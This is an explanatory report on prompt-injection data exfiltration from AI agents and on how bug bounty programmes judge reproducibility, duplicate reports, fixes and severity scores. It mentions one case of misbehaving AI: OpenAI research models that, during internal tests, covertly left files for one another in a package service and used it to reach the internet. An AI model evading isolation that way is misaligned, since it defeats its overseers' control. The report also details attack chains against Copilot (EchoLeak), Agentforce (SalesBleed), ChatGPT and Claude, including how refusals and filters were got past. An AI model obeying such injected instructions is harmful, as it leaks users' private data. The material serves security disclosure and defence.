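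Check Point used this method to get data out of the doctor GPT. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from the environment in which ChatGPT runs code, but lookups still worked. The researchers could also send commands back in through the replies, which gave them remote control of the environment. OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem itself, and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

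Many companies let an agent or a browser contact only the domains on an approved list. The list fails if an attacker can receive data through one of those domains. The attacker may have an account on the approved service, the service may forward requests to other addresses, or the domain may be for sale. ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce, sent data to an approved domain whose registration had expired (The Hacker News, 2025).

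Two customers' environments that cannot contact each other directly may still have access to the same internal service. If one can write data there that the other can read, information can pass between them through the service.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Outsiders cannot use it, but they can send an email to someone who does. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security built an attack that needed nothing more, and reported it privately to Microsoft. They called it EchoLeak. Ravia, who led the research team, explains how it got past each of Microsoft's safeguards:

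1. Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injections in incoming content. The attacker's email was worded as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot would read the email only if its search found it relevant to a question. The researchers made the email very long and repeated the instructions under headings on many workplace topics, such as leave of absence.
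3. When an employee asked about one of those topics, Copilot retrieved the email. It followed the instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the address of an image.
4. Copilot normally removed outside links and images from its answers. The filter missed a less common notation in which the address appears on a separate line.
5. The employee's browser would load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and had a preview service that fetched pages from other addresses. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the stolen data to the attacker's server.

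The email also contained an instruction never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer did not cite it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that the employee would see what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring and deployed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything. On 11 June it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, which it rated critical, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes included removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly gave customers a way to keep outside messages out of Copilot in some situations. This puts a barrier between outside text and company data, but it makes Copilot's answers worse when the relevant information is in an outside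 email.

Some descriptions of EchoLeak are too strong. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, but *Trust No AI* describes a case in the same product from a year earlier, and Willison's list of such cases goes back to 2023. Ravia claims more narrowly that it was the first such attack on a widely used product to need no specific behaviour from the victim. Like the calendar attacks on Gemini, this "zero-click" attack needed the victim to ask an ordinary question. The attacker could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, but that context depended partly on what the victim had asked.

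### SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce's Agentforce runs AI agents on a company's customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce have a public web form, called Web-to-Lead, where potential customers leave their details. Whatever they type goes directly into the records.

Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity Labs used this form to plant hidden instructions. When an agent later processed the new record as part of its normal work, it followed the instructions, looked up other customers' records and leaked company names and deal sizes. The attacker didn't need to log in to Salesforce or get anyone to click anything. Zenity requested only those fields in its test, but says the agent's query tool could typically also reach contacts and other account information.

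Salesforce's Trusted URLs safeguard removes links to unapproved addresses from an agent's output. Zenity got around it with DNS lookups. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September under the name SalesBleed.

Salesforce had dealt with ForcedLeak a year earlier by enforcing a list of approved addresses, and SalesBleed got around that type of control another way, which shows the weakness of fixing leaks one channel at a time. The August fix closed the known leak, but the form is still open to the public and agents still have to read what people submit. Restricting the data agents can access would be a useful second defence. An agent processing one new lead needs that lead's record, and perhaps a few related ones, but has little reason to look up the value of every deal in the company. If it couldn't,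 the next overlooked channel would expose much less data.

### The "coerced insider" path between ChatGPT accounts

ChatGPT runs code in containers, sealed environments that are separate for each account and have no normal internet access. The code often needs extra software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from an internal service running Artifactory. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published a way to leak data through this service.

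Artifactory lets users attach short labels, called properties, to stored packages. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the containers only needed to read packages, but their credentials could also change some properties. The researchers wrote a test property from one account and read it from another. They could send more data by splitting it across several properties.

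An attacker still had to get instructions into the victim's ChatGPT. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained the instructions, or use a custom GPT configured with them. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and checked the package service for a command from the attacker. In the demonstration, the command was to fetch email from the victim's connected Gmail account. ChatGPT put the result in the package service, where the attacker's account collected it.

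According to ETN's *ChatGPT:stä löytyi vakava tietoturva-aukko*, the only sign of this was a small notice beside the answer, "Talked to Gmail". The notice does not amount to permission, because it appeared after the event and did not indicate that the email had gone to another account.

OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service, and the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished its report. The attack relied on both persuading the agent and abusing a vulnerability, although TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* says that it relied on persuasion instead of a vulnerability. Persuasion got ChatGPT to read the email, but the email could reach another account only because OpenAI had given the containers credentials with too much power. OpenAI could fix this conventional access-control mistake without making its model harder to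 persuade.

The attack was also narrower than some headlines implied. It worked only if the victim had Gmail connected and encountered the planted instructions, so an attacker could not choose an account and read its email.

OpenAI's own models had already used a package service to communicate. In August 2026 the company described an incident during internal cybersecurity tests in which research models that were not supposed to communicate left files for one another in Artifactory and later used the service to reach the internet. IlSoftware.it stresses that the two cases involved different flaws, and no outsider planted the instructions in the tests. But a company that finds one such channel has good reason to check every other service that its sealed environments share.

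### Claude's file interface

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, examined a new feature that let Claude's code environment use the network. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed access to a short list of domains that included api.anthropic.com. Programs use that address to work with Claude and to upload files, which go to whichever Anthropic account matches the key the program supplies.

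Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes an attack that begins when the victim asks Claude to summarise a document from the attacker. Instructions in the document make Claude retrieve the victim's most recent conversation, save it as a file and use the attacker's key to upload it to the attacker's account. One upload could contain up to 30 megabytes, far more than fits in a web address.

The attack worked the first time, but then Claude began to refuse, apparently because a visible key looked suspicious. Disguising the key did not reliably prevent the refusals. Rehberger eventually got past them by surrounding the malicious code with a lot of harmless code. The refusals made the attack harder, but users should not rely on them for protection.

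Rehberger reported the leak to Anthropic through HackerOne on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic reversed the decision. It confirmed that data exfiltration flaws like this one were in scope and said it had closed the report by mistake because of a problem with its process.

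The five parts show why the first decision was wrong. The file moved from the victim's account to the attacker's without the victim's approval. Anthropic's documentation warned that Claude could be tricked into sending information to malicious third parties, and advised users to watch it and stop it if it did something unexpected. But a general warning is not permission for a particular transfer, and "Package managers only" would lead most people to expect something safer.

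Rehberger suggested that the code environment should be able to contact only the logged-in user's own Anthropic account. The blog post does not report a fix. On 14 January 2026, Willison (2026) relayed a report of a similar attack on Cowork, another Anthropic product, in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The security firm PromptArmor had connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and then uploaded a file with a hidden injection. Cowork sent documents to the attacker's account through the same approved address, so the channel was evidently still open there after Anthropic had accepted Rehberger's report as in scope.

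### Testing the definition on hard cases

Rehberger's attack on Claude shows why sending data to an approved domain can still be a leak. The attack sends a file to the same address, through the same function, as an upload to the user's own Anthropic account. Only the key is different, and the key determines which account receives the file. The best evidence of the leak is therefore the file as it appears in a second test account, since a network log would show only ordinary traffic to Anthropic.

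The fix depends on how the attacker gets data through the approved domain. If the attacker uses their own account on a shared service, the company can restrict the agent to the user's account. If the service forwards requests, like the Teams preview in EchoLeak, the company can remove it from the approved list or restrict where it forwards them. If the domain has expired, the company has to remove it from the list or regain ownership of it.

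**A system prompt that a chatbot reveals to its own user** is usually a weak case, because the only possible victim is the operator, who may not mind. OpenAI's Safety programme covers exposure of its proprietary information, but OpenAI does not mention system prompts in its announcement. A researcher would have to show what in the prompt deserved protection. If the prompt contains a database password, the report should be about the password, and the fix is to change the password and keep the new one out of the prompt.

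The case would be different if a stranger's email made a company's internal assistant send the stranger its system prompt. An outsider would then have received text that only employees could see, and the remaining question would be how sensitive the text was.

An agent has not leaked data if **the attacker could already read it**. Suppose a colleague who shares a folder with the user emails the mail assistant a hidden instruction, and the assistant sends back a document from that folder. The injection worked, but the colleague learned nothing new. This is easy to overlook in a test, because researchers often own both accounts and may have shared files between them. A careful report shows that the attacker's account was refused when it tried to open the document directly.

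The attacker can still learn something new from documents they can already read. If the assistant sent the colleague a list of the shared files the user had opened that week, it would leak private information even though the colleague could read every file on the list. So the comparison should be between what the attacker knew before and after the attack.

**A leak that needs one click** has all five parts if the click does not amount to permission. In the 2024 attack on Copilot, the victim saw a link but not the inbox data inside it, so clicking the link did not give permission to send that data, just as approving a misleading confirmation would not. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, five months after its discovery.

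Weaker versions of EchoLeak required different actions from the employee. In one, the employee had to click a link in Copilot's answer, which seems quite likely, since people click on links in answers they asked for. In another, the attacker used an image hosted through SharePoint, and the employee first had to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site. Both can leak data, but a programme could reasonably treat the SharePoint version as much less serious. Aim's researchers kept looking and found the Teams route, which needed neither action and so gave Microsoft little reason to dispute the report.

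**A working channel without any sensitive data** is the hardest case. Check Point's researchers wrote a test property from one ChatGPT account and read it from another. No private information moved, so by the definition this was not yet a leak. It was still a security flaw, because OpenAI had separated the accounts' containers to prevent them from exchanging data. A researcher could report it at that stage as a failure of isolation, and could do the same for DNS lookups from an environment that OpenAI described as unable to make direct outbound requests.

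A way to get data out of an agent is much less interesting if it crosses no boundary the vendor promised to enforce. For example, a chatbot may be designed to display images from any website, so showing that an image loads proves very little. The researcher also needs to show that a stranger's text can make the agent put private data into the image's address.

Researchers can invent the private data, like the contract in the mail assistant test. OpenAI's Safety programme asks for an attack that leaks the user's sensitive information, so a researcher with only a test property would do better to start with the Security programme. If the same channel carried a planted email from one test account to another, it would fit the Safety programme's description. Check Point had this stronger evidence once it added Gmail to its demonstration, which also made the risk clear to OpenAI.

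## How often an attack must work, and when two attacks are the same flaw

Check Point needed only one successful test to show that ChatGPT's shared package service could carry messages between accounts, because the channel was either open or closed. Prompt injection is less predictable. The mail assistant may send the contract to the stranger on Monday and ignore an identical email on Tuesday. A programme therefore has to decide how often an attack must work before it will accept a report. It normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, so it also has to decide whether a reworded email exploits a new flaw or the same one.

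### The 50% rule

OpenAI's Safety programme requires third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The March 2026 announcement sets no percentage for the programme's other kinds of agent flaw. According to heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security*, participants must also provide detailed step-by-step instructions.

Other companies ask for reproducible reports without giving a number. In early 2026, Microsoft's bounty for 365 Copilot required a flaw to be reproducible on the latest, fully patched version. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation when it rates severity, so an unreliable attack might get a lower rating instead of a rejection. Anthropic pays nothing for reports that are not detailed enough to reproduce, and its jailbreak programme asks for techniques that work "reliably". Mozilla's 0DIN gives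 no success rate in its scope rules.

The people who check reports have good reason to want a threshold. When Google's staff cannot reproduce an attack, they don't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. If an attack works half the time, staff have a 97% chance of seeing it at least once in five tries. If it works once in a hundred, they need about 300 tries for a 95% chance.

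OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many trials a researcher should run, or what counts as one trial. Suppose an email hijacks the mail assistant one time in ten. An attacker who sends ten of them has a 65% chance that at least one will work, if the attempts are independent. The batch of ten arguably meets the 50% threshold, even though a single email does not. The researcher should report both figures and explain how they got them.

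### What ten trials can show

If an attack works in five trials out of ten, the observed rate is exactly 50%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate a range for the true rate from a small sample. For an observed rate p in n trials, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

If an attack succeeds in 5 of 10 trials, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate is about 24% to 76%. With 50 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%.

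The table shows how likely attacks of different strengths are to reach the threshold, and how likely they are to work at least once if an attacker keeps trying.

| True success rate | At least 5 successes in 10 | At least 50 in 100 | At least 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 92% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

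With ten trials and a 50% threshold, an attack that works 40% of the time passes more than a third of the time, and one that works 60% of the time fails about one time in six. Ten trials are enough to distinguish a strong attack from a very weak one, but they provide little information about attacks near the threshold. A researcher would need at least nine successes in ten for the whole confidence interval to lie above 50%.

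Selective reporting makes this worse. If an attack works 40% of the time, a researcher who runs three batches of ten trials and submits only the best one has a 75% chance of showing at least five successes. The researcher may not be acting dishonestly, since people naturally adjust a test that seems to be going badly. Choosing the number of trials in advance and reporting all of them prevents the problem.

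These calculations also assume the trials are independent. If the researcher repeats an attack in the same conversation, an earlier refusal is still in the model's context and may affect the next answer. Each trial should start in a new session with the same files and memory.

### Attackers who can try again

An attack that works 5% of the time has almost no chance of meeting OpenAI's threshold. But email costs very little to send, so an attacker can try the same attack on many people. An attacker who targets 50 people has a 92% chance of at least one success, and one who targets 1,000 can expect about 50 successes.

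In practice, repetition helps an attacker less than the formula suggests. VentureBeat reports figures from a technical report that Anthropic released with its latest models on 5 February 2026. Against an agent that used a graphical interface, with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, 24 attempts would have reached 99%. The actual rate was lower presumably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

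*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their policies. About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, but participants made every model break its policies for every behaviour they targeted. With a selected set of attacks, the success rate for most models was close to 100% within ten queries.

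That competition included both direct and third-party injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that covered only third-party injection. It had 464 participants, a $40,000 prize pool, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Participants controlled part of an email, file, web page or other content that an agent would read. They had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user in its final answer.

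After the organisers removed exact duplicates, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts had succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Newer models have replaced these. The test also made attacks easier, because attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce.

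These percentages can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 50%. The competition rate is an average over many different attacks, including weak early attempts, whereas OpenAI's threshold applies to how often one particular attack works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran some of the successful attacks on the models they had originally worked on, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time on average. That could mean that half of the attacks always worked or that all of them worked half the time. Under its rule, OpenAI would reject half of the reports in the first case, and every report would be borderline in the second.

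An attacker can also improve an attack between attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one and had plenty of computing power. Some of the attacks used a search program that proposed injections, scored the results and rewrote the most promising ones. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a contest with over 500 participants, people collectively succeeded in every scenario used for comparison, while the search program succeeded in 69% of them.

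A low success rate today may only mean that nobody has worked on the attack for long. A researcher who reports an attack that succeeds 10% of the time could be giving the company early warning, because the same attack might succeed 60% of the time once someone refines it.

The 50% rule is still a sensible way to ration staff time. It keeps out reports that nobody can check and gives researchers a clear target. But it measures danger poorly, because it leaves out how many chances an attacker gets and how much damage one success would do. For example, an attack that steals a company's keys once in 20 tries is more dangerous than one that reliably deletes a newsletter.

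A programme could keep the threshold for ordinary reports and make an exception when the harm is severe and the researcher has logged enough trials. For example, an attack that succeeds five times in 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 21% for its success rate. It falls short of OpenAI's threshold, but anyone who receives thousands of emails would want the flaw fixed.

### What a report should record

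Most of the information that makes a rate credible is easy to collect during testing and hard to reconstruct afterwards. A report should include:

- the model and product version, with the date and time of each trial
- the settings, including connected tools, permission mode, memory and any extended thinking
- the number of trials, chosen before the first one
- every failure, with a note of what the agent did instead
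- a success criterion, also fixed beforehand

A model's settings can affect how often an attack succeeds. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking mode on and 35% with it off.

The definition of a trial can have a much larger effect. Participants in the same competition could try an attack privately, look at the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed to have worked. The success rate was 3.2% across all attempts and 12.8% across the 67,634 submissions. A report that gave the 12.8% figure without explanation would make the attacks look four times as reliable.

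For the mail assistant, a good success criterion is that the invented contract's unique string reaches the researcher's server after one request for a summary. "The assistant mentioned the contract" would be too weak, because the assistant might mention it while warning the user. Ordinary software should also be able to check the criterion. Nasr and colleagues found that AI judges can be fooled in much the same way as the models they judge, and verified their successful attacks by hand.

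Microsoft asked researchers in its 365 Copilot bounty to type a command that displays the conversation's ID, send the conversation through the feedback button and put the ID in their report. The ID lets staff look up the conversation even if the attack fails when they try it. Microsoft also asked researchers to describe how they expected the system to behave.

### When a model update hides the flaw

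A company may change its model between the researcher's last test and the first attempt to reproduce the attack. Google says closely related models can respond differently to the same input and tuning varies over time, so a flaw may disappear and later reappear. Its staff sometimes can't reproduce the behaviour even from a clear report with a video.

Some companies hid prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember the companies as trusted sources. Microsoft has been adding protections against prompt injection to Copilot, and in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce the behaviour that people had previously reported there.

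A failed reproduction is stronger evidence that something has changed if the attack used to work often. If the attack's true success rate was 50%, ten failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times, so something has probably changed. If the rate was 5%, ten failures in a row would happen 60% of the time even if nothing had changed. Staff therefore need the researcher's original success rate to interpret their own result.

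HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for organisations that run programmes on its platform, recommends postponing non-critical updates while a bounty is open. It also recommends announcing any emergency patch with a time and version number. Postponing updates is practical for a short event, but a company with a permanent bounty can't stop improving its product.

It would be fairer to judge the report against the version the researcher tested, if the company can still run it or has a record of the conversation. Requiring a flaw to work on the latest version makes sense for installed software, because the researcher can check the version before submitting, but a company can change an online assistant's model at any time without notice.

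A model update may also leave the underlying problem in place. If the mail assistant now ignores the researcher's email but can still send private text to any address, a different email may work. The company should not close the report as fixed just because the original email no longer works.

### Same wording and same technique

Two identical injections against the same product are duplicates, and a program can find them by comparing the text. Dziemian and colleagues did this for each combination of model and scenario. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, gathered 868,374 records from existing collections and found that 48.8% were exact duplicates, which left 444,498. It then separated reusable templates from the instructions inserted into them and counted 63,529 distinct templates.

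Exact matching misses duplicates when the wording changes slightly. Microsoft found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, but they all used a link that put text into the assistant's prompt and tried to plant something in its memory. Paying a separate bounty for each prompt would make no sense, because the assistant's maker could deal with all of them by asking the user before saving a memory that came from a link.

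*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in training. It introduced the retraining method from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, which did well against fixed attacks but less well against attackers who kept rewriting their attacks. The study began with two existing tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which each train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one works.

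Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 simulated tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of them and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from another benchmark. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection on 19 tasks (47.5%) and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's on 11 (27.5%).

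The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but outside the first case the differences were only one or two tasks out of 40. Even in the first case, the Wilson intervals for 19 and 11 tasks overlap, at about 33% to 63% and 16% to 43%. The results are therefore weak evidence that the larger collection made the defence worse, and better evidence that almost 3,000 additional attacks did not clearly help.

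He and colleagues think this is because each tool found a few tricks and repeated them. Both tools were rewarded for varying their text, which RL-Hammer could do by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

To measure variety in technique, He et al. had a language model explain how each injection redirected the agent, leaving out task details such as account numbers. They turned the explanations into lists of numbers and used these to build a dictionary of recurring techniques. One technique is to announce that the user's task is finished and then start another. A second is to present the malicious request as an item on the agent's own to-do list. A grader model scores how well the dictionary explains any new injection, from 0 to 1.

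The researchers' own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red, receives a bonus of 1 minus this score, but only if the injection works. A reworded version of a known trick therefore gets almost no bonus, much like a duplicate report in a bug bounty. PIPETTE-Red produced 8,299 working injections, not many more than PISmith. When the researchers retrained Qwen3-4B on them in the same way as before, the most successful unfamiliar attack hijacked it on 8 of the 40 tasks, compared with 19 after retraining on PISmith's injections.

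This supports their explanation more strongly but does not prove it. The collections also differed in size and sampling, the researchers have not checked the grader against human judgement, and they do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause.

For someone training a model, technique is a better basis than wording for deciding whether two attacks are the same flaw. It works less well for someone fixing products. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a competition with 1,433 winning attacks across 21 scenarios, many of which shared the same rhetorical approach. A message that gets an expense agent to accept a fake approval from a vice-president is much like one that gets a supply agent to order 50 times too much stock. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical injections from one participant, who told the agent that it was in a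 simulation and gave it a fake control panel. These injections worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

If those scenarios had been real products, one change to the expense agent's approval system would not have protected the supply agent. The participant would have found one weakness shared by many models and a separate missing check in each product where the attack caused harm. The "Comment and Control" attacks on coding agents had the same structure, so it was reasonable for Anthropic, Google and GitHub to pay separate rewards.

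### Same entry point, channel or missing control

Within one product, a report that uses the same entry point as an earlier one is still new if it gets past a protection added after the earlier report, because it shows that the fix was incomplete. For example, in January 2026, after Google had added protections against Nassi and colleagues' calendar attacks, Miggo Security showed that invitations with hidden instructions could still make Gemini act against its user's interests, according to The Next Web.

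Grouping by channel has the opposite problem. Suppose one email makes the mail assistant leak the contract through a web address, and another makes it attach the contract to an outgoing message. A list of permitted addresses for the fetch tool would stop only the first. But requiring the assistant to ask before sending any private file to a new recipient would stop both.

Some attacks need several weaknesses at once. CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft Partner* describes an attack by Varonis Threat Labs that combined three vulnerabilities, none of them especially worrying on its own. Microsoft gave the whole chain one identifier, CVE-2026-42824, and rated it critical. A single identifier makes sense for a public record of one attack, but it is not enough to decide whether a later attack that uses one of the three weaknesses is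 a duplicate. That would depend on whether Microsoft had fixed that weakness or only another part of the chain.

In all of these cases, the most useful test is whether one specific, workable change would reliably stop both attacks. If so, they are the same flaw for that company. "Make the model ignore malicious instructions" is too broad, because it would turn every prompt injection into one flaw, and nobody knows how to do it reliably. A developer can make and test a narrower change, such as "check the recipient before sending a private file."

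Whether two attacks are the same flaw can therefore depend on which fix the company chooses. If the mail assistant's maker limits the fetch tool, a later report about attachments describes a new flaw, but if it adds the recipient check, that report is a duplicate. A researcher can't know this in advance, so it is worth trying a second entry point and a second channel before submitting. A report that shows both leaks and identifies the missing recipient check is more useful to the company than two reports with different emails, and the company can't reject half of it as a duplicate.

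Microsoft's Copilot bounty takes the idea of a shared fix further by excluding known patterns even while Microsoft is only "actively investigating broad mitigations". The first person to find a particular leak could therefore earn nothing if it fits a known pattern.

This exclusion is reasonable when the broad fix will cover the leak, because paying for every instance would reward people for finding more examples of something engineers already understand. But "investigating" might last for months and produce nothing, and an outsider can't see how wide the category is. Microsoft could make the exclusion fairer by telling the researcher which change it expects to solve the problem, then testing the reported attack against that change. If the attack still worked, the original report should count as new, dated from when the researcher sent it.

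### What counts as a fix

Experiments by He and colleagues also allow a comparison of several kinds of fix. The researchers ran five static attacks against the small Qwen model and recorded how often the attacks succeeded and how often the agent still completed the user's task.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
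|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious content | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious content | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL | Separates planning from untrusted text | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | Retrains the model | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

Filters can be quick to add because the model stays the same, but the ones in this test discarded the whole email or document when they found something suspicious, including the parts the agent needed. An attacker could exploit that by putting a crude injection in a shared file to stop the assistant from reading it. Filters also do badly against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues got past PromptGuard more than 90% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time, though they still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

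**Retraining** had the best results in the table, and the agent became slightly better at its ordinary work. PIPETTE trains the model to look for instructions in what it has just read and to check that each planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. It also gives feedback on individual tokens, so the model can learn which part of its response went wrong. A model told only whether the whole task passed or failed may learn to stop whenever something looks suspicious, which protects the user but leaves the task unfinished.

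PIPETTE's good results may depend on weak attackers. He and colleagues used only a small model to write the adaptive attacks. The stronger of their two searches succeeded 12.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, an older defence based on retraining, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with a similar kind of search. The underlying models may explain part of this difference, since He and colleagues' search succeeded only 17.5% of the time against their version without any defence. Still, PIPETTE could do much worse against the attackers that Nasr and colleagues used.

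**Separation**, as in CaMeL, instead uses one model to write a plan from the user's request alone and another, which has no tools, to read the untrusted text. The plan is already fixed, so an injected instruction can't add a tool call to it. This makes the assistant less flexible, because it sometimes has to read a document before it can choose its next step. CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked.

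Closing a channel or adding a permission check can be even more dependable if ordinary software enforces it. An attacker can't get past a list of permitted addresses by rewording the email. But closing a channel protects only that channel, as Salesforce discovered with SalesBleed. A permission check can cover several, but it relies on the user to notice a wrong recipient.

The type of fix determines how to test it. For an address list, the company can try a forbidden address and confirm that the tool refuses it, then check redirects and other obvious ways around the list. Retraining only changes the odds that an attack works. If an attack used to work half the time and now fails in ten trials out of ten, the Wilson interval for its new success rate runs from 0% to about 28%. A hundred failures in a hundred trials would lower the upper limit to about 4%, but only for the wording tested. The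 company should therefore also try new wordings and techniques, preferably with a tester who adapts the attack after each failure.

Under the programmes' terms, a warning in the documentation does not normally count as a fix. Microsoft's 365 Copilot bounty excluded vulnerabilities that the company addresses by updating the documentation without changing the product. This exclusion is reasonable if users were relying on something the company never promised. It would be a bad reason to reject a report about a leak that happens in ordinary use, because the company could then disqualify a real flaw by writing a warning instead of fixing the code.

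Partial fixes leave room for further reports. After Guan's attack on its code-review tool, for example, Anthropic blocked a single command. Guan had already identified the underlying problem, and would have a fair claim to credit if Anthropic later restricted commands more broadly. Someone else who merely tried the next command would have a weaker claim. But once a company has told users that a flaw is fixed, a working bypass is new information, and the company should not treat a report of it as a duplicate.

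## Severity and reward: how agent flaws are rated and paid

After a programme accepts a report as a new flaw, it decides how serious the flaw is and what to pay. Some companies rate a flaw by looking up the harm in a table, while others put the flaw's properties into a formula. EchoLeak, the attack in which one email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an employee's data, is critical under both of Microsoft's methods. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) applied the same formula and got a lower score.

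### Rating by harm

In Microsoft's severity table for AI systems, a prompt injection that takes another user's data is Critical, or Important if the victim has to click. Microsoft treats the table as a guideline and also considers how easy the attack is, but it publishes no scale for that.

The table is quick to use and easy to explain to a researcher. But its ratings depend on the method of attack as well as the harm, so the same loss to a user can be rated differently. If a hidden instruction makes an agent send a user's confidential text to an attacker without the user clicking anything, the flaw is Critical. If the attacker gets the same text by questioning the model, Microsoft calls that input extraction and rates it no higher than Important.

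### EchoLeak's CVSS score

CVSS, the standard severity formula, breaks the judgement into smaller ones. Version 3.1 has eight basic metrics. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows the settings that Microsoft and NVD chose for EchoLeak:

| Metric | What it asks | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker be? | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low | Low |
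| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account or special rights? | None | None |
| User interaction | Does somebody else have to do something? | None | None |
| Scope | Does the harm reach beyond what the vulnerable component controls? | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | How much information leaks? | High | High |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | Low | None |
| Availability | How much does the attack disrupt the service? | None | None |
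| **Score** | | **9.3, critical** | **7.5, high** |

The network and privileges settings are reasonable, since anyone who could email the employee could try the attack. The low complexity rating is more debatable, because the email had to get past a classifier and match the employee's question. The researchers made a match likely by covering many workplace topics, which is a fair argument for "low". Microsoft's score would have been 7.5 if it had rated complexity "high".

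The user interaction rating is also debatable. A social media post quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* notes that the email sits unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question. CVSS 3.1 offers only "none" and "required", and "required" would have lowered Microsoft's score to 8.2. The "passive" setting in CVSS 4.0 fits better.

CVSS assigns a number to each setting. The first four metrics give an exploitability score:

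8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Microsoft and NVD agree up to this point. For the impact, the formula combines the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. High confidentiality loss counts as 0.56 and low integrity loss as 0.22:

Microsoft: 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0) ≈ 0.657

NVD: 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 0.56

With scope unchanged, the formula multiplies this by 6.42 and adds exploitability, so NVD's total is 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5. With scope changed, a steeper formula turns Microsoft's 0.657 into an impact of 4.72 and also raises the total by 8%, giving 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) ≈ 9.3.

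Scope makes the larger difference. Changing only that setting would raise NVD's score to 8.6, while changing only integrity would raise it to 8.2.

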